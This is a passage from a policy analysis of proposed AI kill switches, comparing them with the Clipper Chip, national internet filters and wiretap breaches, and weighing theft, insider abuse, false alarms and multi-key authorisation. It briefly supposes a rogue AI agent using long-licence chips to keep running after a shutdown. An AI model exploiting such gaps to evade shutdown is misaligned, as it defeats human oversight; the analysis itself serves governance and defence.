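A mistaken shutdown does damage that Clipper couldn't. A phone call still goes through if the police are listening, but a hospital can't use an AI system that has stopped. A two-day closure of the escrow agencies would have delayed investigators without disabling any telephones, whereas a similar closure at an issuer of chip licences could stop lawful chips from working. Critics who rely on the Clipper comparison may therefore be understating the risk of accidents.

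The rules for each use of Clipper were also stricter than those Lieu and Moran propose. Investigators normally needed a court order and then the cooperation of two agencies to get the key for a single device. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a judge would become involved only after the shutdown, and only if the company went to court. A shutdown order could affect everyone who used the model. If an emergency leaves no time for a hearing, the order should be reviewed quickly afterwards, but the July draft doesn't guarantee that.

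### Whether buyers could go elsewhere

People could get encryption without buying a Clipper phone. Americans could download PGP, a strong but hard-to-use encryption program, for free. A software industry study in June 1993 found 143 foreign and 133 American encryption products on the market. Blaze argues that Clipper would have failed economically even if people had trusted it, because it made encryption expensive again just as it was becoming nearly free.

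This doesn't apply to AI chips. Data centres need the hardware anyway, few companies can make it, and no free download can replace it. The extra circuits for an off switch might also be cheap. The buyers are easier to reach than millions of telephone users, since a handful of American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. A requirement to install switches could therefore succeed even though Clipper failed.

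Critics of the Clipper Chip objected that criminals would use other encryption. That objection is stronger against a kill switch for a particular model, because anyone can download an open-weight model instead, just as they could download PGP.

A concentrated market also gives its companies political power. In the 1990s Microsoft and its allies lobbied hard against the Clipper Chip, and most of the interviewees said this was decisive. The companies that would have to build and buy chips with kill switches are at least as powerful, and Nvidia has already objected.

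Foreign buyers are the best reason to take the comparison seriously, because their expected refusal did more than anything else to end key escrow. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) explains that wiretap-ready American products would lose sales wherever customers could buy comparable local ones without the feature. Many customers had that option in 1993. AI chips have fewer substitutes, and Huawei can't make nearly enough, so a foreign cloud company might accept an American kill switch for a few years. But it would still have a reason to help build up a competitor. A presidential advisory committee found in 1998 that encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had all benefited from American export policy.

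However, officials accepted the prediction about foreign buyers without testing it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thinks the government might have made escrow acceptable abroad by letting each country hold the keys for products sold there. Turkey, for example, would have held the keys to phones sold in Turkey.

The equivalent for AI chips would be for each buyer's own government to issue the licences. This might well satisfy a French or Malaysian company that was worried about Washington. It would also suit a country that wanted to be able to stop a dangerous AI system in its own data centres. But it would give up what American supporters of chip controls most want, the power to disable smuggled chips and influence what happens abroad. The commercial lesson of Clipper therefore counts heavily against a switch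 that Washington controls worldwide, but much less against one controlled by the country where the chip is.

### How voluntary was "voluntary"?

Five industry organisations and 200 individuals told NIST they wanted guarantees that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. The FBI had in fact recommended, in a classified 1992 report, prohibiting encryption that agents couldn't unlock in real time. When the White House announced the chip, it called legal restrictions "a fundamental policy question" and left the matter open. By February 1994, according to NIST, the administration had promised not to propose new laws limiting encryption, and no ban ever passed.

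Meanwhile, the government used export licences to push companies towards escrow. Companies needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and many didn't want the expense of making a separate, weaker version for export, so the licensing rules also influenced what Americans could buy at home.

Most of the AI proposals are openly compulsory, so the complaint about a disguised mandate doesn't apply to Lieu and Moran's bill or to Britain's NC12. It fits the Chip Security Act better, because the prospect of looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms is much the same inducement officials offered for key escrow. Representative Foster's plan for operating licences also resembles what the FBI wanted, except that he has announced it publicly. The encryption dispute suggests that opponents are right to ask what officials want next, but also that they can win at the next stage if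 they organise.

### Did the government need it?

Law enforcement warned in the 1990s that encryption would let criminals evade investigation. In 2011, Blaze checked this warning against the government's latest annual wiretap report. Investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it had not prevented them from getting the evidence in any of the six. Police had found other ways to get it, usually because a readable copy of the message, or its key, was on a computer. Dorothy Denning, an academic who had been one of Clipper's most prominent defenders, later said that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto".

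The figures are from before phones encrypted their contents by default, and Baker believes the harm the NSA predicted is only now occurring. The figures still show that officials can overestimate their need for a built-in control when they have other methods.

For AI, the other method is a shutdown order. Commerce stopped Fable 5 with a letter, so it is hard to argue that the government needs a switch in every chip to deal with a cooperative American company. The need is more plausible for smuggled chips or an owner who would ignore an order, because officials have fewer alternatives in those cases. The consequences of failure also differ. If encryption defeats a wiretap, the police lose evidence in one case, but supporters of kill switches fear an AI system that nobody could stop afterwards. People who think that danger is realistic can accept everything Blaze says about wiretaps and still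 want the switch.

Few people ever had a Clipper device, so nobody learned whether the agencies would have kept to court orders or whether a later government would have found other uses for the keys. National internet filters are better evidence of how officials use an installed control over the years, since several states have built them and kept them running.

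## What do national internet filters show about controls built into networks?

A national internet filter blocks or slows websites and services that a government chooses. China tried to put one on every new PC, Russia has built one into its internet providers' networks, and Australia planned to make providers block a secret list. The Chinese and Russian filters both went well beyond their stated purpose. This overreach is a serious warning about powers to suspend an AI model's users or disable some of its abilities, but a weaker warning about powers to shut down a whole model.

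### Green Dam on the home computer

On 19 May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers that every new PC sold in the country after 1 July must come with a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort. The stated purpose was to protect children from harmful material, mainly pornography. The government had paid the developer, Jinhui, 40 million yuan for a one-year contract. In *China's Green Dam*, the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that tracked censorship around the world, wrote that it knew of no other country that had required a particular filtering product.

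Green Dam checked web addresses against blocklists and looked for pictures with large areas of skin colour, except close-ups of faces. It also monitored what people typed, even in a simple text editor, and closed the program if it found a banned phrase. In the OpenNet Initiative's tests, visiting epochtimes.com, the site of a newspaper critical of the Chinese government, closed the whole browser. After that, typing "e" in the address bar could close it again, because the browser would suggest the address from its history.

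In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009) decrypted the program's word lists and found obscenities alongside politically sensitive phrases, such as references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. After less than 12 hours of testing, they also found two ways for an outsider to take control of a computer running Green Dam. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each web address, and a longer address would spill into adjacent memory. Any website could therefore send a visitor to a specially made address and run its own code on the visitor's PC. The blocklist updates had a similar flaw, and they travelled over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could pretend to be the update server.

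Jinhui fixed the first flaw within days. Wolchok and colleagues then found another in just over an hour. The new version checked the length of each part of a web request but allowed the total to exceed the available memory.

An update in June also changed what Green Dam blocked. Afterwards, the OpenNet Initiative could open every site on the first page of Google results for "sex", while the program still closed browsers over political and religious content. The group thought this was probably a mistake. The likely cause is that the update turned off blocklists that Jinhui had copied from an American filter. Even so, anyone who had switched on automatic updates would have been left, without notice, with a purely political filter in a program meant to protect their children.

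McDonald (2009) reported for the Associated Press that the government postponed the mandate hours before it was due to take effect, after pressure from inside and outside China, though several PC makers shipped the software anyway. On 13 August the minister, Li Yizhong, said consumers could choose whether to install it. Schools and internet cafes would still have to, according to Xinhua's *Minister says Green Dam unbound on PC* (2009). OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) noted that by October some of these schools and cafes had removed the program or never installed it.

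So opponents can defeat a compulsory control even in a one-party state. But the government could give up Green Dam because it still had the Great Firewall, the much larger filtering system on the country's networks. According to a US diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, computer industry representatives did not rule out similar controls returning in another form.

### Russia's boxes in other people's networks

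Russia used to leave filtering to its internet providers. Roskomnadzor, the media and internet regulator, kept a register of banned sites, and each provider blocked them with its own equipment. *Decentralized Control* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2020) showed that this could produce large-scale censorship without a central system like China's. By 2021 the register contained more than 100,000 website names and internet addresses, but providers used different blocking methods, some of which worked better than others.

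A law signed on 1 May 2019 gave Roskomnadzor control of filtering by requiring providers to install filtering boxes that it supplies and operates remotely. The law's stated purpose is to protect the "stability, security, and integrity" of Russia's public network. Mass installation of the boxes, known as TSPU (from the Russian for "technical measures to combat threats"), began in 2020.

A filtering box sits on the connection between a user and the rest of the internet. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the website's name in readable form. The box compares that name with a list and, if it finds a match, can break the connection, discard the data or slow it down. The internet provider houses the box but has no control over the list.

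*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect Russia's filtering boxes from abroad. Computers sometimes split a piece of data into fragments, and a box discards the whole piece if there are more than 45 fragments. The researchers sent harmless fragmented data to about four million internet-connected devices in Russia and looked for this limit. They found more than a million devices behind at least one box, in 650 networks. Most of the boxes were very close to the users, so they could also filter traffic that never left Russia.

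The researchers also tested 10,000 names recently added to the register, using home connections from three providers. One provider's own system blocked only 1,302 of them, and another's blocked only 3,943. The boxes blocked more, and they blocked the same names everywhere. They also blocked some services that weren't on the register, including Google News, Google's app store and NordVPN. NordVPN is a virtual private network (VPN), which helps users get around filters by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to another computer.

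Providers that were slow to update their lists had therefore been limiting censorship, intentionally or not, but Roskomnadzor no longer depended on the providers once it controlled the boxes.

### How slowing Twitter also slowed Reddit

The first known nationwide use of the boxes began on 10 March 2021, when Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter down because the company had not removed posts that Russia considered illegal. The regulator said the measure covered all mobile services and half of fixed-line ones.

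Xue, Ramesh and colleagues began taking measurements within hours (*Throttling Twitter*, 2021). The boxes limited Twitter connections to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second by discarding any data above that rate. At that speed, the researchers' 383-kilobyte test picture would take more than 20 seconds to load. Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only audio, video and graphics, but the researchers found that it was also slowing a server that held code Twitter needed to work.

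Twitter shortens links using the address t.co, and the original rule applied to any name containing those four characters. Reddit.com and microsoft.com both contain them, so the boxes slowed those sites too. Roskomnadzor took more than 24 hours to correct the rule. Until 2 April, the boxes still slowed any name ending in "twitter.com", whoever owned it. The boxes could also interfere with a provider's whole service. One provider, OBIT, had to route its traffic around them to recover from an outage, which ended the Twitter slowdown for its customers for about two days.

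Despite these errors, the slowdown achieved its purpose. Twitter removed 91% of the material Russia had complained about, and on 17 May Roskomnadzor restored normal speeds on fixed lines but not on mobile networks. A week later Russia was threatening to slow down Google over videos on YouTube. Xue and colleagues point out that slowing a service suits a censor because users can't easily tell it from ordinary congestion.

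### From slowing one site to approving every site

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter to about a twenty-fifth of the 2021 speed. By 4 March providers were blocking both Twitter and Facebook, according to OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022). Within days they were also blocking news organisations, including the BBC and Deutsche Welle.

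Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* reports that Roskomnadzor began slowing YouTube in 2024. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, the country's most popular messaging services, and in November it began degrading WhatsApp more generally to push people towards Max, a state-backed alternative. In February 2026 it began restricting Telegram more broadly. By late March only about one in four attempts to reach Telegram's mobile and web versions succeeded. Roskomnadzor also said it had blocked 469 VPN services. The boxes covered 80% of traffic in 2023 and now cover nearly all of it, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*.

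Russian authorities have also shut down mobile internet in many places since June 2025. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) reports that this included parts of the network in Moscow and St Petersburg in March 2026. Re: Russia notes that some observers saw the shutdowns as tests of whitelists. Under a whitelist, the network blocks everything except approved sites, so a new site stays unavailable until an official approves it.

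On 3 April 2026, payments failed at Russian banks. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed the blocking of VPNs, and Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) mentions reports of overloaded filtering systems. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's banks face major service outages amid internet crackdown* reports that the Russian newspaper Kommersant attributed the outage to a fault at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank. Durov was in a dispute with the filter's operators and Kommersant is pro-Kremlin, so neither account is conclusive.

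Industry sources say that overloaded filtering boxes also sometimes let all traffic through, which briefly restores services that Roskomnadzor has blocked. The filter has affected least the people best prepared to get around it. In the second half of March, pro-government channels on Telegram lost 40% of their views, while opposition channels, whose audiences were more used to VPNs, lost 17%.

Roskomnadzor has since added a machine-learning system alongside the boxes, at a cost of 2.27 billion roubles, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). In October, another ministry proposed using AI to find VPNs, and experts warned that it could block services by mistake.

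The boxes are only partly to blame for this. Russia was already censoring the internet before it had them, and the war gave the government a much stronger motive. The boxes let Roskomnadzor act more quickly and uniformly, without having to disclose as much. Without them, the government would have had to rely on the same providers that had blocked only some of the register.

### The dentist on Australia's list

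Australia's plan is a useful comparison because the country is a democracy and the plan's main purpose, fighting child sexual abuse material, had wide support. The government first paid for filtering software that families could install at home. People downloaded or ordered only 137,000 copies, in a country with more than 6 million internet subscribers, and a teenager soon explained online how to disable it. The government then proposed making internet providers filter the internet using a secret blocklist kept by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA).

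In March 2009 WikiLeaks published a list of about 2,400 web addresses, which it said was the blacklist kept by ACMA, Australia's communications regulator. The list included two bus companies, a dental surgery, a tour operator, online poker sites and several Wikipedia entries, according to Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*.

The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that the list was genuine and said ACMA's list had contained 1,061 addresses on the date in question (Winterford, 2009, *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*). He accepted that the two lists overlapped. A manager at the dental surgery said ACMA had confirmed that her site was on the real one (Gelineau, 2009, *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*). Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, gives the most plausible explanation in *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist*.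 It thought WikiLeaks had the official list plus some extra entries, perhaps from a company that sold filters or from older versions. The dates on the entries closely matched the numbers ACMA had published.

The leaked list therefore doesn't show that the government wanted to block every site on it. But Conroy admitted a week later that at least one site had been wrongly blocked during trials, according to the Associated Press (2009). Without a leak, the owner of a lawful business might never have learned why customers couldn't reach its website. Owners also had no right of appeal.

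People disagreed about the filter's scope before it existed. Crikey, an Australian news site, cites seven statements in which the government said the filter would cover all the "prohibited content" on ACMA's list. Conroy then said the government had never intended to go that far. He wanted to block only material that had been refused classification, a category that includes child abuse imagery but also detailed instruction in crime or drug use. The scope narrowed under public scrutiny, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

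### Do filters always spread?

The best counter-example is in the United States, where schools and libraries must filter content harmful to minors to receive some federal funding. Librarians can turn the filter off for adults, and several companies sell suitable products. As of 2009, courts had upheld this rule but had found broader compulsory filtering unconstitutional, partly because parents could protect children with software at home while restricting speech less.

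This is encouraging, but a library filter is much easier to keep narrow than Russia's boxes. The librarian decides how to use it, and no federal official can add a newspaper to every library's blocklist overnight. The American example suggests that a filter is more likely to stay limited if the people who host it can change or disable it. But a kill switch meant to work against an owner who resists has to keep working even when the host wants to disable it.

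A few famous cases also cannot show how often filters expand, because researchers and journalists have more reason to study a filter that blocks newspapers than one that blocks only what its operators promised.

### How closely a kill switch resembles a filter

The studies of Green Dam and the Twitter slowdown are about censorship and appeared years before the AI kill switch bills. Whether their findings apply to an AI kill switch depends on what the switch can target and who operates it.

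| Control | Who carries out the decision | Can it single out a target? | Would the public notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's filtering boxes | The regulator's own equipment | Yes, a site or service | Blocking, usually; slowing, often not |
| Order to shut down a model | The company | Yes, a model | Yes |
| Order to suspend users or disable an ability | The company | Yes, a user or a type of use | Perhaps not |
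| Basic chip licence | The chip | Only chips, whatever they are running | Perhaps not |
| Chip licence for approved models only | The chip | Yes, a model | The developer would |

A filter affects what millions of people read every day, and once it exists, officials can block another newspaper with little extra effort. Fully shutting down an AI model is much more disruptive, and the outcry over Fable 5 gave officials good reason not to make such orders routine. Supporters of a kill switch can fairly argue that its use is therefore less likely to expand gradually than filtering was in Russia.

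Milder measures, such as suspending some users or disabling one of a model's abilities under Lieu and Moran's bill, are less disruptive and more closely resemble internet filters. They need a rule that separates the dangerous use from everything that resembles it, which the "t.co" rule failed to do. If an AI service had 100 million users and a rule wrongly matched one in 10,000 of them, 10,000 innocent people would lose access, and most would have no way of knowing that a government was involved.

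Disabling one of a model's abilities could also come close to censorship. A government might first have a company block help with cyberattacks, then ask it to block instructions for using a VPN because hackers use VPNs too. The sponsors' best reply is that their bill limits emergency orders and requires a report to Congress, whereas Roskomnadzor could block sites through its boxes without listing them in the public register. These differences are real, but the bill's milder measures could apply before an incident has happened.

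A government can also use a restriction as leverage. Russia slowed Twitter until the company deleted posts, then threatened Google. In June the US government restored Fable 5 after Anthropic made promises about testing and reporting. Those promises dealt with security, the government's stated reason for the order, whereas Russia wanted to control what people could say. But a government could use the same method just as well to make demands unrelated to security.

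Russia's experience matters most for the choice between ordering companies to act and building in a control that the government operates. A company that receives an order can question it, sue or tell its customers. Russian providers didn't need to do any of these to keep thousands of banned sites available, because being slow to block them was enough. This protection has limits, since the old system still blocked a great deal, but it is another reason to prefer shutdown orders wherever companies are likely to obey them.

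Like Russia's filtering boxes, a basic chip licence is a control that private firms host and somebody else operates. It would be a poor tool for censorship, though, because it can't distinguish one model from another. A licence that allowed only approved models would work like a Russian whitelist, and the government might delay approving a model that criticised it.

Conroy rejected the comparison between his filter and China's, saying, "It is possible to support a blacklist and support free speech." American supporters of a kill switch could make a similar argument, since the United States has courts and a free press that Russia lacks. Australia's experience partly supports them, because public scrutiny helped to narrow the plan before it could take effect. But it also shows that a democratic government can propose a secret list with no appeal.

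## Could the switch be stolen, misused by insiders or fired by mistake?

Roskomnadzor had legal control of the filters it misused. Someone who was never meant to control a kill switch could also gain access to it, or the switch could stop lawful machines by accident.

The security objection is that a switch able to stop many machines at once would be an attractive target. As more hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on those machines, an attacker has more to gain from seizing the switch, while stealing a key or bribing an official remains about as difficult as before. At some point the switch becomes worth a major effort by a foreign intelligence service, and few organisations can keep such a service out indefinitely.

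Some hostile states would probably want to steal the switch. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into infrastructure companies. The companies offered little worth spying on, so US intelligence agencies think the group was mainly preparing to disrupt them. A stolen off switch would be useful to such a group, which could save it for a crisis.

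Developers can already turn off their own models, so an intruder with enough access to a developer's systems can too. A law requiring companies to keep that ability therefore adds little danger. A switch inside the chip would add more, since Nvidia says its chips have none today.

Nobody has operated a kill switch for AI chips on a large scale. The nearest evidence comes from the systems phone companies use for lawful wiretaps.

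### How intruders used wiretap systems

In Greece, police who want a wiretap take a court warrant to the phone company. On the Ericsson equipment that Vodafone Greece used, staff would normally enter the request in a management program. The exchange, the computer that connects calls, would then copy the target's calls to a police line. The program and the exchange each keep a list of taps, so an auditor can compare the two and find any tap that nobody requested.

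Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that a software upgrade in early 2003 put the tapping function into Vodafone Greece's exchanges, but the company hadn't bought the program for managing it. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. They used the tapping function to copy calls and send them to mobile phones they controlled.

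They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, several peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The software hid itself from technicians who listed the programs running on an exchange. Typing six spaces after a harmless command turned off the exchange's log.

The intruders exposed their operation on 24 January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated and found the software in the copies that exchanges regularly make of their memory. Vodafone removed it on 8 March, seven months after the intruders installed it.

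By removing the rogue software so quickly, Vodafone probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The company also wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' sign-in books on the usual schedule. Greece's communications privacy authority fined it €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007, investigators still didn't know who was responsible. Help from someone inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but there was no conclusive evidence of it.

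The American breaches were much larger. In October 2024 news organisations reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into US phone and internet companies. The intrusions dated back to at least 2019, and the group had targeted about 80 countries, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). The FBI warned at least 600 organisations that the group had taken an interest in their systems. The group breached at least nine large American providers, including Verizon and AT&T, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026).

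At several of these companies, the hackers reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to design networks that can carry out such requests. The FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some of the information covered by court orders. The hackers also targeted both 2024 presidential campaigns, and in some cases intercepted audio and text, according to The Record.

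The wiretap law doesn't explain the whole breach. A senior FBI official said wiretap systems were only one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). Some of the flaws the hackers used dated from 2018, and many phone companies had never installed the available fixes. These accounts contain no claim that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, which may only have been a valuable target once they were inside. The Greek case is better evidence for the security objection, because the intruders there used the built-in function itself.

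Hackers have since reached the government's end of the system too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets communicate with. The intruders entered through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could use the numbers to identify whom the FBI was watching. On 4 December *The New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China had probably entered more government systems with an advanced AI hacking tool. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that these included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

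A law requiring an off switch should require companies and officials to secure it from the start, so that Congress could avoid a mistake it made with wiretaps. Congress required phone carriers to provide wiretap access in 1994, but the Federal Communications Commission did not rule until January 2025 that the same law obliges them to protect sensitive phone information from hackers, a ruling that EPIC (2025) supported. In *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the commission later rolled back the safeguards it had adopted after the Salt Typhoon breaches, and that senators responded with a bill for voluntary standards.

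### Four ways a switch could fail

The wiretap cases involve theft and possibly help from insiders. A kill switch could also go wrong because of a false alarm or a failure in the computers that issue chip licences. The danger depends on the kind of switch.

| Failure | Order to a company | Stop command sent to chips | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | No central key to steal | A thief can stop chips | A thief can keep unauthorised chips running |
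| Insider abuse | An official orders a shutdown on bad grounds | An official stops chips directly | An official refuses licences or gives them to friends |
| False alarm | A model stops within hours | Chips stop at once | Chips stop gradually |
| Outage at the issuer | Models keep running | Chips keep running | Chips stop as their licences expire |

A forged order is less dangerous than a stolen key because staff who receive an order can phone the department to check that it is genuine. An intruder could still break into a developer and use its internal controls, much as the intruders did at Vodafone, but could stop only that developer's models.

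A thief can't use a stolen licensing key to stop chips, but an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable them permanently, because nobody could sign another licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. These backups make the key somewhat easier to steal, because a thief has more places to look.

The paper also proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. If 20 keys covered a million chips equally, a thief with one key could license up to 50,000 of them. The design is mainly meant to prevent misuse on the scale of 10,000 chips, and the issuer would need more than 100 keys to keep each batch below that size. The design fixes the matching public keys in the chip's circuits, so the issuer couldn't simply replace a stolen key on chips it had already sold.

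**Insider abuse.** Every switch is vulnerable to insider abuse because somebody must have the authority to use it. An official who abuses a shutdown order has to send it to a company, whose lawyers will read it the same day. An official in a licensing office could act more quietly, for instance by delaying one firm's renewals or issuing spare licences to another. In the Athens wiretapping case, missing records made it much harder for investigators to tell whether an insider had helped.

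Connecting a switch directly to an automatic monitor would be especially risky because of false alarms. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, and the monitor always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over ten years it would give three or four false alarms and one real one, so nearly four in five shutdowns would be mistakes. A person could check each alarm first, but might have little time and no data except the monitor's own.

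An attacker might also fake evidence of an emergency. This could be easier than stealing a key, because officials would carry out the shutdown themselves. The shutdown would also take useful tools away from security defenders, as the June order did.

Chip licences allow more time to correct an error. If officials wrongly refuse to renew a company's seven-day licences but reverse the decision within a day, only a seventh of its chips will have stopped.

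Licences do worst on outages, since even a two-day failure at the issuer could stop more than a quarter of the chips on seven-day licences. An attacker could cause such a failure without stealing anything.

Of the three kinds of switch, an order has the fewest technical weaknesses, provided the company obeys it.

### Requiring several people to agree

Designers usually address theft and insider abuse through shared authorisation. The issuer divides control among several key holders, and the switch works only if enough of them sign. If three of five holders must sign, a thief would have to compromise at least three, but the switch would still work if two were unreachable.

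Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising any one holder. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2, or about 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances of compromising four or all five gives a total of about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single holder.

Suppose each holder also has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. The switch fails if at least three are unreachable. By the same method, the chance of that is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. The 5% and 10% are only illustrative, but they show how the number of signatures affects each risk.

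| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance an attacker can misuse the switch | Chance the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures would make misuse extremely unlikely, but the switch would fail in about two out of five emergencies. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise at these odds.

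These figures are for a stop command, which the holders sign to stop chips. With chip licences, the holders sign to keep chips running, so 0.12% is the chance that an attacker could issue unauthorised licences, and 0.9% is the chance that too few holders are available to renew lawful ones. Such a shortage would stop chips only if it lasted until their licences expired.

Requiring three of five holders to sign also avoids the weakness of a two-agency rule for licences. No single holder could stop chips by refusing to sign, because any three willing holders could still renew the licences.

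### Why the holders might fail together

The calculation treats each holder's risk as independent, which is optimistic. If all five store their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose every key. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw, the overall chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more holders with the same device would not bring it below 1%.

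Five US government agencies would therefore be a poor choice of key holders. *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one hacking group used the same tools to target networks at NASA, the Federal Reserve, the National Institutes of Health, the Senate and three government departments. One skilled group could plausibly target all five key holders at once, though targeting a network isn't the same as getting into it.

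Political pressure can have the same effect as hacking. A president who can dismiss three of the five holders can probably get three signatures. Lieu and Moran's bill would have three officials confer. Congress could require all three to agree before any shutdown, but they all serve the same president.

A judge, a state official, an allied government and a technical body outside government would be more independent of one another. They would also be slower to reach, and an ally might refuse to sign for diplomatic reasons, so the 10% figure would be too low. A cyberattack serious enough to justify a shutdown might also disrupt the holders' communications and make them unreachable together.

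Undetected break-ins are another weakness, because they accumulate. Salt Typhoon was active for about five years before the US government discovered it. If an attacker has a 5% chance each year of compromising each holder and nobody notices, the chance that a given holder has been compromised rises to 23% after five years. The chance that the attacker controls at least three of the five holders is then about 8%, nearly 70 times the one-year figure.

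The holders can reduce this risk by replacing their keys regularly. Some cryptographic schemes divide a key into shares and let the holders exchange them for new ones without changing the public key in the chips. The old shares then become useless unless an attacker has already collected enough of them to use the key.

Shared authorisation offers much less protection against false alarms. Five honest people who receive the same misleading report may all sign. To guard against this, at least some of them would need their own evidence and technical advisers, which would slow the decision.

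### Open designs and public logs

Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws, as Blaze did with the Clipper system. The safest time to publish is before manufacturing begins, because a software update can't repair a chip's circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that, without a major effort, security mechanisms on AI chips will "likely have irreparable design flaws". It suggests putting the checks in separate hardware, which specialists could design for security without delaying the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend routine audits against a security standard written for AI chips.

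Officials may resist this kind of openness. CISA, which would administer the switch under Lieu and Moran's bill, withheld a 2022 report on weaknesses in American phone networks for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon breaches. He probably overstates the case, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses it described only for early reconnaissance and got in another way. But publication would have given phone companies and their customers a better chance of judging the danger for themselves.

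A public log would make misuse easier to detect. The issuer would record every licence, refusal and stop command in a file that officials could add to but not alter. An auditor could then compare authorised shutdowns with actual ones. Vodafone couldn't make a comparable check because it lacked the management program.

The log has to be kept where an intruder in the main system can't reach it. In Athens the intruders' software could turn off the exchange's own log, so Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer with its own software. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes that the security blocks on each chip could also sign records of the computing they allow. Those records might reveal chips running on licences the issuer never recorded. They could also reveal a customer's business, so officials would have to keep some details private.

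### Slowing down first, and keeping hospitals running

If officials slowed a model or a group of chips before stopping it, the company could object to a false alarm before the shutdown. But at a tenth of its normal speed, an AI agent could still finish an hour's hacking in ten hours. Slowing is therefore better suited to an uncertain warning than to an attack in progress. Officials should tell the company immediately, because it might otherwise mistake the slowdown for a technical fault.

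Hospitals and utilities also need a backup that doesn't depend on whatever officials have switched off. An older model from the same developer would be enough if the order covered only the newest one, but not if a cloud provider had closed the developer's whole account. Switching to another developer wouldn't help during a licensing outage if both companies' chips needed renewals from the same office. Staff should be able to continue essential work for a time without AI, and they would need to practise doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service, CISA already runs cybersecurity exercises with government and private organisations every two years. It could add an AI shutdown to them.

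A regulator could also give hospitals longer licences, so that their chips would keep running through an outage. Those chips would be more attractive to a thief or a rogue AI agent, because they would also keep running after a deliberate shutdown. Limiting each hospital to a few such chips would reduce this risk but not remove it, since eight chips might be enough to run a stolen model.

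## Which rights would a shutdown power affect, and what could limit it?

Shared keys and public logs make a kill switch harder to misuse, but in the United States, the Constitution and any limits Congress adds determine when anyone may lawfully use it. The Constitution probably wouldn't stop officials from shutting down a model that was attacking other computers. It would give a company better arguments against an order that rested on weak evidence or targeted what a model tells people.

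### Is an AI model a form of speech?

Anyone who challenged a shutdown under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would first have to persuade a court that the amendment covers AI models. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which came out of the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 that source code like his is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court also held that the licensing rules gave officials too much freedom to censor it. Those rules were an earlier version of the export regulations that Lutnick used against Fable 5.

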